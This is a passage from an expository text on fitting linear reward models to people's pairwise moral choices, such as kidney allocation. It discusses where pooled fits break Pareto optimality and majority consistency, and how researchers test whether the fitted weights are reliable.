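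Proportional Sequential Borda, a rule that does not use fixed weights, did much better, raising the lowest agreement in the same kidney data to about 19%. It picks the Borda winner for the top place, reduces the influence of the people who supported that winner, and repeats the process for the next place. However, no single set of exchange rates can summarise its decisions.

The evidence on how much people disagree is inconsistent. *The End Justifies the Mean* reports an average angle of 21° between two people's weights in its Moral Machine data, which implies that they would agree on about 88% of evenly spread comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues found typical splits of 70 to 30 in data from the same website, and two people drawn at random from such a split agree only about 58% of the time. The two teams used different participants, features and test cases. Errors in individual fits may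 also look like disagreement, and the individual models of Wojtowicz and colleagues predicted only about 60% of held-out Moral Machine answers. A researcher should therefore check how reliable the individual weights are before choosing a rule designed for a divided community.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest protecting people from harm instead of guaranteeing them a share of agreement. Their rule maximises total utility among outcomes in which nobody falls below a chosen floor, such as the utility they would get if the program chose at random. This amounts to a weighted average that gives extra influence to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the Community Alignment data, both the ordinary average and the pooled fit left some of the 2,387 participants worse off than random choice would have. The floor prevented this, and most of the resulting loss of utility for everyone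 else came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences. Unlike an entitlement to agreement, the floor depends on how much each decision matters to a person, so it requires utilities that are comparable across people, which pairwise choices alone cannot provide.

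## When a pooled fit overrides what everyone agrees on

A pooled fit can score option b above option a even when every participant prefers a. Collecting more data or eliminating mistakes in the answers does not prevent this. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues examined whether pooled linear fits meet two requirements from voting theory.

*Pareto optimality* protects unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers a to b, the fitted weights must give a the higher score.

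*Pairwise majority consistency* requires the fit to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of options, if such a ranking exists and some set of weights produces it. The requirement does not apply when the majority preferences form a cycle or when no weights can produce the ranking.

### Which loss functions fail

Ge and colleagues prove that a pooled linear fit fails both requirements whenever the loss function meets two conditions:

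- The penalty is never negative, and at some lead it is lower than at a tie.
- The loss is either strictly convex (its curve bends upwards everywhere), or convex and never rising as the chosen option's lead grows.

The theorem covers the logistic, probit, exponential and squared losses, which are strictly convex. It also covers the hinge and squared hinge losses, which are linear in places but never increase as the lead grows. It does not cover the 0-1 loss, which counts disagreements and isn't convex. But Ge and colleagues show separately that weights chosen to minimise this loss can also reverse a unanimous preference, although they satisfy majority consistency.

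Failing here means that, for each such loss, the fit breaks the requirement for at least one community and one set of options. The theorem otherwise assumes conditions favourable to the fit, namely that everyone judges by a linear utility and ranks all the options without error, and that every pair counts equally.

A pooled fit can override a unanimous preference because its scores must be linear in the features. If each option has its own separate score and everyone compares every pair, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by Borda count, which never reverses a unanimous preference. A linear model cannot adjust one option's score without changing others, which matters once there are enough options. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, prove that with d features, some choice of weights satisfies any set of unanimous and majority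 preferences that doesn't form a cycle, provided there are at most d + 1 options and their feature vectors are in general position. Moral surveys usually have many more options than that, so this guarantee usually doesn't apply to them.

### A counterexample with six options

Suppose a community judges three options, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), each described by two features. 60% of people have weights (1, 1) and rank the options a, b, c from best to worst. The other 40% have weights (−1, 0) and rank them c, b, a, so the community splits 60 to 40 on every pair.

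Under the logistic loss, a 60–40 split is fitted best by a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The fit can't give all three pairs that lead, because a's lead over c is the sum of the other two. The best compromise is 0.27 for a over b, 0.27 for b over c and 0.54 for a over c. Since a has one more unit of feature 1 than b and the same amount of feature 2, the weight on feature 1 is 0.27. But b has one more unit of both features than c, so the two weights must also add up to 0.27. The weight on feature 2 is therefore zero, even though 60% of the community cares about it as much as feature 1 and nobody is against it.

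We now add a near-copy of each option: a′ = (1.99, 1), b′ = (0.99, 1) and c′ = (−0.01, 0.02). Option c′ has slightly less of feature 1 and slightly more of feature 2 than c. The majority prefer c′ because they gain twice as much as they give up, and the minority prefer it because they want less of feature 1.

| Option | Majority's score | Minority's score | Score from the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
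| a | 3 | −2 | 0.542 |
| a′ | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.540 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 0.283 |
| b′ | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.280 |
| c′ | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fit to all 15 pairs has weights of about 0.26 and 0.02 and ranks c above c′, which violates Pareto optimality. It also violates majority consistency, because the weights (1, 1) produce the majority's ranking, which agrees with the majority judgement on every pair.

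The unanimous pair has so little influence because its options barely differ. Replacing the pooled weights with the majority's would lower the penalty on that pair only from 0.694 to 0.688, but it would raise the average penalty on the comparison of a with c from 0.68 to 1.25. The other comparisons therefore determine the weights, which in turn determine the order of c and c′.

These numbers come from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), which corrects a slip in the original. The published proof combines weights of (1, 1) with an upward shift smaller than the sideways one, which would make the majority prefer c. The example needs the upward shift to be larger, and Rawat makes it twice the sideways one. Nasipuri and colleagues also note that the theorem holds despite the error.

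Reversing the order of c and c′ does little harm, since both groups see a difference of only 0.01, but the same weights can do more harm in later cases. Between (−1, 2) and (0, 0), both groups prefer the first option by a full point, yet the fit still ranks the second higher. The survey happened to include only a tiny difference in that direction, but future decisions may involve larger ones.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a more alarming example with only four options. Two thirds of people care only about having more of feature 1, and one third only about having more of feature 2. For the logistic loss, their construction puts two options at about (1.52, −2.04) and (1.88, −2.75), a third at (0, 0), and a fourth slightly above the third on both features. As the gap between the third and fourth shrinks, the pooled weights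 approach −1 on both features. The fitted model therefore gives higher scores to options with less of either feature, although nobody in the community has a negative weight. Among the options that are far apart, those with more of feature 1 have much less of feature 2, so negative weights can still rank them as the majority does.

### Why averaging individual weights is safe

If every person's weights favour a feature difference x, then so does their average, because

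w̄ · x = (w₁ · x + w₂ · x + … + wₙ · x)/n

and every term on the right is positive. The average of individual weights therefore cannot break Pareto optimality. In the six-option example the average is (0.2, 0.6), which puts c′ ahead of c by 0.01. The argument still works if the researcher rescales each person's weights or gives some people more influence than others, as long as nobody's influence is negative.

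The converse also holds. If people share any preference at all, weights that preserve every shared preference, including those about options nobody has seen yet, must be proportional to some weighted average of the individual weights. The pooled weights, 0.26 on feature 1 and 0.02 on feature 2, are not, because every weighted average of (1, 1) and (−1, 0) puts at least as much weight on feature 2 as on feature 1.

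The guarantee applies to the fitted individual weights, which may differ from the true ones. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example of a single person with weights (0.5, 1) who compares the options (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). She prefers the third to the second. If the fit requires the squares of the weights to sum to 1, minimising the logistic loss gives weights of about (1.00, 0.06), which reverse that preference. Because the weights are limited, the fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature to widen the utility gaps in the two comparisons with large feature differences. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. So does disagreement in a pooled fit, because a large utility difference in a disputed direction produces a large loss on the judgements it contradicts.

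Averaging does not satisfy majority consistency. In the earlier example with 40 people at (3, 1) and 60 at (1, 2), the average weights ranked option A above B, although the majority preferred B. It is debatable whether this is a fault. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that with two camps, majority consistency can require the fit to switch entirely from one camp's weights to the other's when the first camp's support falls from 51% to 49%. Many people would prefer a compromise between the two sets of weights.

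### A rule that builds the ranking from the top

Ge and colleagues first tried changing the loss so that it penalises disagreement with the majority on each pair, rather than with each person. This achieves majority consistency, but no rule that uses only which side has the majority on each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality as well.

Compromise options cause the difficulty. Suppose three people each care almost entirely about a different feature. Three specialist options each have one unit of a different feature, and a compromise has a quarter of a unit of all three. Two of the three people prefer the compromise to any given specialist. But if the weights are not negative, the compromise scores at most three quarters as much as the best specialist, so it cannot come first. The proof uses a version with four features, nine options and five people. Whichever option a rule places above the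 compromise, there is a community with the same majorities in which everyone prefers the compromise to that option. A rule that uses only the majorities must treat these communities identically.

Their solution, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, also uses information about unanimity. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats by a majority. The rule considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Within these rankings, it gives first place to the option with the highest Copeland score among those that can come first, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The rule satisfies both requirements. If most people rank an option first, the rule does too, and the winner stays first if somebody moves it up in their ranking.

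Rawat compared this rule with a pooled Bradley–Terry fit on simulated answers to the six-option example, in 30 runs at each sample size. The Bradley–Terry fit broke both requirements more often as the data grew, and with 2,000 answers per pair it broke them in every run. The new rule never broke Pareto optimality, and with 100 or more answers per pair it never broke majority consistency. Both methods usually ranked option a first, so the choice of rule made little difference to the top place. The answers were noisy enough that each group would choose c′ over c only about 62% of the time, so a researcher who saw only the answers would find a moderate majority for c′ and no sign that the preference was unanimous.

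The rule has other drawbacks. It requires knowing which option the majority prefers in every pair and whether that preference is unanimous, and the number of linear programs to solve grows with the square of the number of options. Two groups that produce the same ranking separately can produce a different one when combined. Most importantly for anyone reporting a community's weights, the rule selects a ranking, and many sets of weights can produce the same ranking. In the six-option example, any positive weights produce the selected ranking if the weight on feature 2 is more than half the weight on feature 1, so one unit of feature 1 could be worth anything from almost nothing to almost two units of feature 2.

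### Adding a correction to each option

The Copeland rule returns nothing if no weights satisfy all the unanimous preferences, which can happen when people don't judge by a linear utility. Nasipuri and colleagues, writing in October 2026, avoid this by adding a separate correction to each option's linear score:

score of option c = w · x_c + e_c

A linear program chooses the weights and a correction to each option's score. It minimizes the total size of the corrections while keeping the preferred option in every unanimous or majority pair ahead by at least a chosen margin. The weights must lie between −1 and 1. If the majorities form a cycle, the method orders the options by their number of defeats and drops the majorities that conflict with this order, but it never drops a unanimous preference. The corrected scores satisfy both requirements for any features and any preferences. For example,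 a small bonus can now put the compromise option first.

Corrections exist only for options that were in the survey, so for a new patient the researcher has to rely on the weights alone, which carry no guarantee. The weights can even get more pairs wrong than necessary. In one example from the paper, a single person ranks four options whose only feature has the values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The total correction is smallest with a negative weight, which gets four of the six pairs wrong without the corrections, while a positive weight would get only two wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore added a second version of the program, which also adds a penalty for each pair on which the weights alone fail to reach the margin.

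The total correction depends on the margin, so it doesn't by itself measure how far a community's preferences are from linear. Halving the margin at least halves the upper limit on the smallest total correction, so we can learn little from a small total until we compare it with the margin. A total above zero also doesn't prove that linear weights are inadequate, because the margin may be too large for weights between −1 and 1.

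### Changing the comparisons instead

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the same loss function and ask whether richer models or better comparisons would solve the problem. Richer models do not, because even with squares, interactions and higher powers of the features added, up to any fixed limit, the fit can still reverse a unanimous preference. Their counterexample for squares and interactions uses eight options and three people. Small neural networks of fixed width can fail too.

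Choosing the comparisons well can make a pooled linear fit satisfy Pareto optimality. This holds if the feature differences between the paired options all have the same length and their directions are spread evenly, and if at least two people have weights that point in different directions. The loss must also be convex and bounded below, never increase as the chosen option's lead grows, and be differentiable with a negative slope at a tie.

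The proof is geometric. With such even data, each person's total penalty depends only on the size of the fitted weights and their angle to that person's own weights. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, rotating them towards the feature difference that everyone favours could reduce their angle to everyone's weights at once. Every person's penalty would then fall, so the original fitted weights could not have been the best.

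Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the Bradley–Terry loss still fails when the directions of the feature differences are spread perfectly evenly but their lengths trace out an ellipse, so that differences in feature 2 tend to be larger than those in feature 1. The proof uses two groups of almost equal size with almost exactly opposite weights. If the ellipse is 10% taller than it is wide, the fitted exchange rate is off by only about 3%, but this is enough to override a unanimous preference because the groups agree on very little, and the few preferences they share are close to ties. Lengths can vary without causing this failure if they vary in the same way in every direction and for every person.

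The simplest remedy is to divide each feature difference by its length before calculating the loss. In the six-option example, this gives the comparison between c′ and c as much influence as any other. The fitted weights change from about (0.26, 0.02) to about (0.10, 0.97), and the fit now satisfies both requirements. But the exchange rate falls from about 11 units of feature 2 per unit of feature 1 to a tenth of a unit, whereas the average of individual weights gives a third.

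Equalising the lengths also discards information when answers are noisy, because people choose more consistently when the options are further apart. A fit to rescaled differences may therefore get the weights wrong even for one person. Lengths and directions also depend on the units, so recording waiting time in months would change which comparisons count as evenly spread. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether there is a meaningful standard of evenness to aim for. Majority consistency can fail even with perfectly even data.

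### How often this happens with real answers

Of these papers, only the one by Nasipuri and colleagues reports violation rates from real people. It uses data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic. The researchers used a language model to convert each statement into 768 numerical features, which they reduced to fewer in some tests. The table shows how often the weights, without corrections, reversed the group's preference.

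| Statements | Features | Unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs, linear program | Other majority pairs, Bradley–Terry | Other majority pairs, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 14.9% | 13.7% | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| 400 | 100 | 5.7% | 5.9% | 29.0% | 17.3% |
| 2,000 | 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 16.1% |
| 2,000 | 768 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 22.7% | 1.7% |

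The linear program here is the version that penalizes errors made by the weights themselves. It agreed with more majorities than the Bradley–Terry fit in every test, but with 150 to 500 features it also reversed more unanimous preferences. This is probably because it counts a 5–0 preference the same as a 3–2 preference, while the Bradley–Terry loss adds up all five people's answers.

These rates don't measure how often the mechanism in the counterexample occurs. The theorem assumes that everyone judges by a linear utility in the recorded features, but a real group may agree about something the features don't capture. There may then be no weights that satisfy every unanimous preference, and averaging individual weights might not help either. The rates fall as the number of features grows, which suggests that poor features explain many of the reversals. The researchers also measured the rates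 on the same pairs they used for fitting. They restricted the Bradley–Terry weights to between −1 and 1 and allowed only 100 optimisation steps, so a less restricted fit might do better.

Judging from the table's rates and the overall rate of reversals, about a quarter of the pairs in the largest test were unanimous, but only five people had to agree. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimity is much rarer among hundreds of participants. They consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that a developer wants a chatbot to follow. In a large moral survey, one careless click can remove a unanimous preference from the data, so a researcher would do better to look for pairs on which, say, 95% of people agree.

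In the kidney data of Freedman and colleagues, the pooled fit probably did not override any unanimous preference, because it ranked the eight patients in the same order as the model with a separate score for each. Every participant compared all the pairs, so that model cannot reverse a unanimous preference if each participant's choices follow a consistent ranking. Researchers can make the same comparison in any survey that shows everyone all pairs from a short list of options. It does not cover patients outside the list, for whom researchers would need to check the pooled weights against individual ones.

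## Checking whether the weights were recovered

Fitting the model produces weights for any participant, even one who answered at random. Researchers can't observe a real person's true weights, so they have to test the fit indirectly, and each test detects only some kinds of error.

### Simulating participants with known weights

The cheapest test, which *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* calls *parameter recovery*, needs no participants. The researcher picks some weights, simulates answers from them, fits the model to those answers and compares the fitted weights with the original ones. The simulated participants should see the same questions as the real ones and answer just as many. If the fitted weights are far off, either the code has a bug or the survey doesn't contain enough information.

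The guide recommends simulating weights in the range that real people have, because extreme values are hard to recover. For example, a participant who almost never contradicts herself would give nearly the same answers if her choice precision doubled. The guide also advises plotting the fitted weights against the true ones instead of relying on their correlation, which is still perfect if every fitted weight is 50% too large. If two fitted weights are correlated when the true ones were independent, the fit is compensating for changes in one weight by changing the other, as happens when two features usually move together.

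Recovery tends to get worse as the number of weights grows. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) simulated choices from utility functions with one to nine parameters. The correlation between true and fitted values fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.44 with nine. Some of those parameters were exponents that curve the utility function. These were generally the hardest to recover, so a linear model with the same number of parameters might do better.

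A simulation that fails to recover the weights is strong evidence against a survey design, but one that succeeds shows only that the method works for people who behave exactly as the model assumes. The simulation by Noothigattu and colleagues, which compared the winners of votes under true and fitted weights, has the same limit.

### Predicting held-out judgements

The most common test on real data is to fit the weights to some of a person's judgements and predict the rest. *Accuracy* is the share of held-out judgements that the model predicts correctly. *Log loss* is the average logistic loss on the same judgements, so it also depends on the probabilities the model assigned. The loss on a judgement is 0.11 if the model gave the chosen option a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if the probability was 10%. Predicting 50% every time gives a log loss of 0.693.

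Wojtowicz and colleagues ran this test on four datasets in 2026. They divided each person's comparisons into five parts, fitted a model to four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They compared a linear model with a quadratic one, which adds the square of each feature so that, for example, each extra life-year can count for less than the one before.

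| Data | Comparisons per person | Log loss, linear | Log loss, quadratic | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, quadratic | People the quadratic model helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 0.285 | 0.263 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 56 of 77 |
| 412 Food Rescue | 45 | 0.447 | 0.542 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 3 of 19 |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 1.005 | 2.024 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1 of 200 |
| Community Alignment | 57 | 0.512 | 0.544 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 1,079 of 2,387 |

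The quadratic model did better on both measures only for kidneys, where each person had answered hundreds of questions. In the food data, it raised the number of weights from 7 to 14, with only about 36 comparisons for fitting them. For Moral Machine, Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried adding the product of every pair of features. This gave a log loss of 1.976 and an accuracy of 58.1%, again worse than the linear model.

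These results support using a linear model when each person gives only a few dozen answers. They don't show that people's utilities are linear, because the quadratic model could have done worse only for lack of data. The quadratic model did better on the kidney data, which had the most answers per person.

### Why the Moral Machine fits did worse than a coin toss

The linear model predicted 60.1% of the Moral Machine judgements correctly, but its log loss of 1.005 is much worse than the 0.693 of a coin toss because the model was overconfident. A model with the same accuracy that assigned 60.1% confidence to every prediction would have a log loss of 0.673. To reach 1.005, it would have to assign about 91% confidence every time. The quadratic model's log loss of 2.024 corresponds to about 99% confidence.

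This overconfidence comes from having too few answers per weight. With 69 comparisons per person, each fit used about 55 to estimate 20 weights, or fewer than three comparisons per weight. Suppose each weight had exactly three separate comparisons and the participant flipped a coin every time. If the answers split 3 to 0, the best-fitting weight would be infinite, and if they split 2 to 1, it would be ln 2, or 0.69. The model would therefore give one option a probability of at least 67%, even though the participant had no preference. A dilemma with several characters adds several of these errors together, which can make the predicted lead even larger.

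The problem also arises when people don't answer at random. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) shows that fitted weights tend to have the right sign but be too large when there are many features relative to observations. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that logistic regression is somewhat overconfident even when the model is correct and observations greatly outnumber features.

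According to *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2019), a penalty on large weights makes it possible to recover the weights even when there are too few observations for an unpenalised estimate to exist. Wojtowicz and colleagues used an L2 penalty, but it was evidently too weak for these data. They also entered each Moral Machine training comparison twice, once in each order, because the dataset records only the preferred option. The second copy adds no information, but it doubles the total loss without changing the penalty, which halves the penalty's influence.

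If a person's weights are all too large by the same factor, the exchange rates between them are still right. A researcher can use some held-out judgements to choose a common factor for shrinking the weights, then check the log loss on the rest. If the loss stays close to 0.693, the weights contain little information about that person. Many of the Moral Machine fits would probably fail this check, because their individual accuracy was only 60%.

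### Refitting on random halves

Another test is to divide each person's answers into two random halves, fit a model to each half and compare the results. If the halves give very different exchange rates, there were too few answers. If they agree, random error is small, but the weights could still be biased, because both halves have the same features, penalty and wording and so share any error those cause.

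Wojtowicz and colleagues ran a split-half test on *participation externalities*, not on the weights. A participation externality is the change in one person's utility when a program's training data include another person's answers. The table gives the correlation between the externalities from the two halves. The other columns compare the linear and quadratic models, each fitted to all the answers.

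| Data | Externalities, first half vs second half | Externalities, linear vs quadratic | Each person's utility, linear vs quadratic | Utility lost by assuming linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.1% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.9% |
| Moral Machine | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 1.7% |
| Community Alignment | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 4.0% |

The Moral Machine figure of 0.08 means that two halves of the same people's answers give almost unrelated externalities. The weights may be more reliable, because an externality depends on the weights of at least two people and so combines their errors. Suppose an externality were the product of two independent numbers, one from each person, that average zero across people. If each number had a split-half correlation of 0.28, the product's correlation would be only 0.08. We therefore can't tell from the published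 figures how reliable anyone's exchange rates are.

Wojtowicz and colleagues fairly defend the linear model by pointing out that switching to a quadratic model changes the externalities no more than using a different half of the data does. But the linear and quadratic fits use the same answers, so they share many random errors. This may be why their Moral Machine externalities correlate at 0.58, while those from the two halves of the data correlate at only 0.08.

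### Asking the same people again

Random halves mix answers from different days, so they can't show whether a person's views changed. To check that, researchers need to repeat questions over time, as Boerstler and colleagues did in two studies. Study Two produced the repeated-session kidney data described earlier. Study One followed the same schedule but described patients by life gained, child dependents, past drinking and serious crimes. It recruited 30 people, of whom 19 answered enough questions to be included.

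Every session included the same six comparisons, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers varied the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right so that participants would be less likely to recognise the repeated comparisons. They discarded any session in which a participant gave the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten.

Participants in Study Two departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time on the three divisive comparisons and almost never on the three easy ones. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six comparisons. In Study One, participants also changed their answers very rarely on the three easy comparisons, and did so 4.7%, 6.1% and 10.3% of the time on the three harder ones.

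These rates understate inconsistency because the researchers use the same answers to identify a person's usual answer and to count departures from it. Someone who answered ten times by flipping a coin would match their own more common answer about 62% of the time on average, not 50%. A departure rate of 14% should therefore be compared with a maximum of around 40%.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes in participants' answers. In Study Two, participants took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one comparison. They also had to confirm every choice, and revised fewer than 2% of them. The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain the changes either, since the patients in one of the easy comparisons differed on all five.

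Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session and counted how often two models picked the same patient across all possible comparisons. As a baseline, they generated answers from a fixed list of rules, such as always choosing the patient who had waited longer and using the next feature only to break ties. The table shows the average agreement between logistic models.

| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
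|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| Fixed rules, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |

Even perfectly consistent rules produced models that disagreed on about 10% of comparisons, because each model learned from only one session's answers. In Study Two, real people's models disagreed on about 17%. The researchers take the gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the baseline contains no noise, so a person with fixed weights who sometimes answered at random would also have a disagreement rate above 10%. A better baseline would simulate fixed weights with each participant's own choice precision.

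People agreed with themselves only five percentage points more than they agreed with others. The gap is small partly because self-agreement was measured with session models, which used about 60 answers each, while agreement between people was measured with models that used up to 600. Having fewer answers adds estimation error, which lowers self-agreement, so the true gap is probably larger.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight features. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions. They departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models from different sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a rank correlation of −0.12), which would not be expected if the weights were fixed and the noise random. People whose answers and models were both less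 stable than average were also harder to predict. For one kind of model, their error rate was 16 percentage points higher than the most stable group's.

### Comparing accuracy with consistency

If people contradict themselves, no model can predict all their answers, so a fair test compares a model's accuracy with the best possible accuracy. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this for the kidney data, where 23% of the questions repeated one the person had already seen. They report that people answered 6.9% of these repeats differently and conclude that no model of an individual could be more than 93.1% accurate. The linear model predicted 89.9% of the repeats and the quadratic model 92.5%.

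The ceiling on a model's accuracy depends on what "differently" means. Suppose a person answers a question ten times and gives an unusual answer once. Then 10% of the answers depart from the usual one, but nine of the 45 pairs of answers, or 20%, disagree. The best model is right 90% of the time. If 6.9% is the share of answers that depart from a person's usual answer, the ceiling is 93.1%. If it is the share of pairs that disagree, the ceiling could be anywhere from 93.1% to about 96.5%.

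The first definition is probably correct. Boerstler and colleagues, who collected the data, report that people gave their usual answer to repeated questions 93.1% of the time in Study Two. Under that definition, about two thirds of the linear model's errors on repeated questions were unavoidable.

The quadratic model's near-perfect result on the repeated questions may partly reflect having seen them during fitting. Each appeared up to twenty times, so unless the researchers kept all copies of a question together when splitting the data, the model had usually seen it before. The overall accuracies imply that, on the other questions, the linear model predicted roughly 87.2% of answers correctly and the quadratic model 88.1%, a gap of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 on the repeats. The ceiling also comes from only six questions, three of which nearly everyone found easy, and it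 may be different for other kidney comparisons.

Wojtowicz and colleagues give no ceiling for the other datasets. A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that it could be much lower for chatbot responses. Ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. We would expect 68% agreement if people gave their usual answer 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. That would put the ceiling at 80%, or lower if consistency varies between questions. The 74.5% accuracy on Community Alignment might therefore be close to the limit, although the two studies used different people and tasks.

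### Noise, learning or no settled view

People may change their answers because they make random errors around fixed weights, in which case asking more questions will average out the errors. Their weights may also change as they think about the problem, in which case later answers should count for more. If they have no settled view, more data can make an exchange rate look precise even though it isn't meaningful.

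The kidney studies contain some evidence for each explanation. Changes were concentrated in close calls, as the noise explanation predicts, though Boerstler and colleagues note that people may also be truly indifferent between such patients. Keswani and colleagues found that people with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people could have been working out what mattered to them, or they could have been tired and taking shortcuts, and the researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which. They also report that the least stable group's weights shifted increasingly over time, with a correlation of 0.74, but their measure is a running total of the changes in each session, so it can never fall.

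Interviews show that some people form their views while answering. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered as they discussed it. One said a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish such *constructed preferences*, which depend on what comes to mind at the time, from *non-attitudes*, which are answers from people with no opinion. They examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of the same chatbot exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classified 14 as constructed preferences and 25 as non-attitudes, including one person's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for a simple greeting. Because they selected only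 inconsistent ratings and classified them largely by content, these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are. Choosing who gets a kidney raises serious considerations, so changed answers there are more likely to reflect constructed preferences.

Survey design can help distinguish these explanations. If people have fixed weights and make independent errors, their answers to a repeated question should disagree as often within a session as between different weeks. If their weights drift, answers from different weeks should disagree more often. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can reveal constructed preferences, because people with settled views should give the same answer.

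Consistent answers don't prove that the weights are valid. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always interprets "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test while answering a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. Participants' own accounts can also differ from their fitted weights. Keswani and colleagues asked people who finished all five sessions to score each feature's influence. These scores differed most from the fitted models among people with stable answers. They rated several features as influential, although only a few explained most of their choices.

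### Equal accuracy, different exchange rates

Even if a participant is perfectly consistent, we may not be able to tell her exchange rate from a model's accuracy. Suppose she treats one year of waiting as equal to 3.5 life-years, and one fitted model estimates the rate as 2 while another estimates it as 7. We test both models on every pair of different patients that can be made from Study Two's values for life-years and waiting time, with all other features equal.

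| Extra life-years of one patient per extra year of waiting of the other | Pairings | Participant chooses | Fit with a rate of 2 | Fit with a rate of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade-off | 260 | the patient who is better off on neither count worse | same | same |
| 0.83 to 1.67 | 22 | longer wait | longer wait | longer wait |
| 2.5 or 3.33 | 34 | longer wait | more life-years | longer wait |
| 3.75 to 6.25 | 34 | more life-years | more life-years | longer wait |
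| 7.5 to 12.5 | 30 | more life-years | more life-years | more life-years |

Each fit is wrong in 34 of the 380 pairings, so both have an accuracy of 91.1%, even though the weight on a year of waiting is three and a half times as large in one as in the other.

Noise makes the errors harder to detect. If the participant's weights are 0.10 per life-year and 0.35 per year of waiting, the logistic model implies that the true weights would predict 77.2% of her answers, compared with 76.0% for the fit with a rate of 2 and 75.4% for the fit with a rate of 7. It would take about 21,000 held-out answers to distinguish the difference between the two fits from sampling error. Log loss would need fewer answers, because it also depends on the size of each predicted lead.

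The quickest check is to sort the trade-offs by the extra life-years offered per extra year of waiting. The participant usually favours the patient who has waited longer when the ratio is 3.33, but usually favours the patient who would gain more life-years when it is 3.75. Her exchange rate must lie between 3.33 and 3.75, which rules out both fits.

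## How a missing moral distinction distorts the weights

The recorded features may leave out something that participants care about. It still affects their answers, so the fitted model may attribute its effect to a recorded feature, treat it as noise, or average over cases that people judge differently. Testing on held-out judgements from the same survey often doesn't reveal the error, because the same feature is missing from that data.

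### An unrecorded feature that goes along with a recorded one

Suppose participants read short descriptions of two kidney patients. In every comparison, one patient is younger than the other, and one of the two has children at home. Participants give youth and parenthood a weight of 1 each, but the researcher records only age. In 75% of comparisons, the younger patient is also the parent.

In those comparisons the younger patient has 2 more units of utility, so under the logistic model participants choose that patient 88.1% of the time. In the other 25%, the two considerations cancel out, so participants choose each patient half the time. Overall, participants choose the younger patient in 0.75 × 88.1% + 0.25 × 50% = 78.6% of comparisons. The weight that reproduces this share is ln(0.786/0.214) = 1.30, which overstates the importance of youth by 30%.

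The same calculation works for any number of features. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) explains that a logistic regression that omits a relevant variable still converges to particular weights as the data grow, called the *least false values*. At these weights, for every recorded feature, the average of the feature times the predicted probability equals the average of the feature times the true probability. With one feature that always differs by one unit, this means that the predicted probability matches the overall share of choices.

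| Comparisons in which the younger patient is also the parent | Younger patient chosen | Fitted weight on youth | Younger patient's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 59.5% | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 69.0% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 61% | 73.2% | 1.01 | 1.22 |
| 75% | 78.6% | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The true weight on youth is 1 in every row. If the younger patient is never the parent, youth appears not to matter at all.

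This problem can arise even when the patients are invented. A participant who reads only that one patient is 30 and the other 70 may assume that the younger one has children to look after, and the weight on age would then partly reflect that assumption.

### An unrecorded feature that is unrelated to the recorded one

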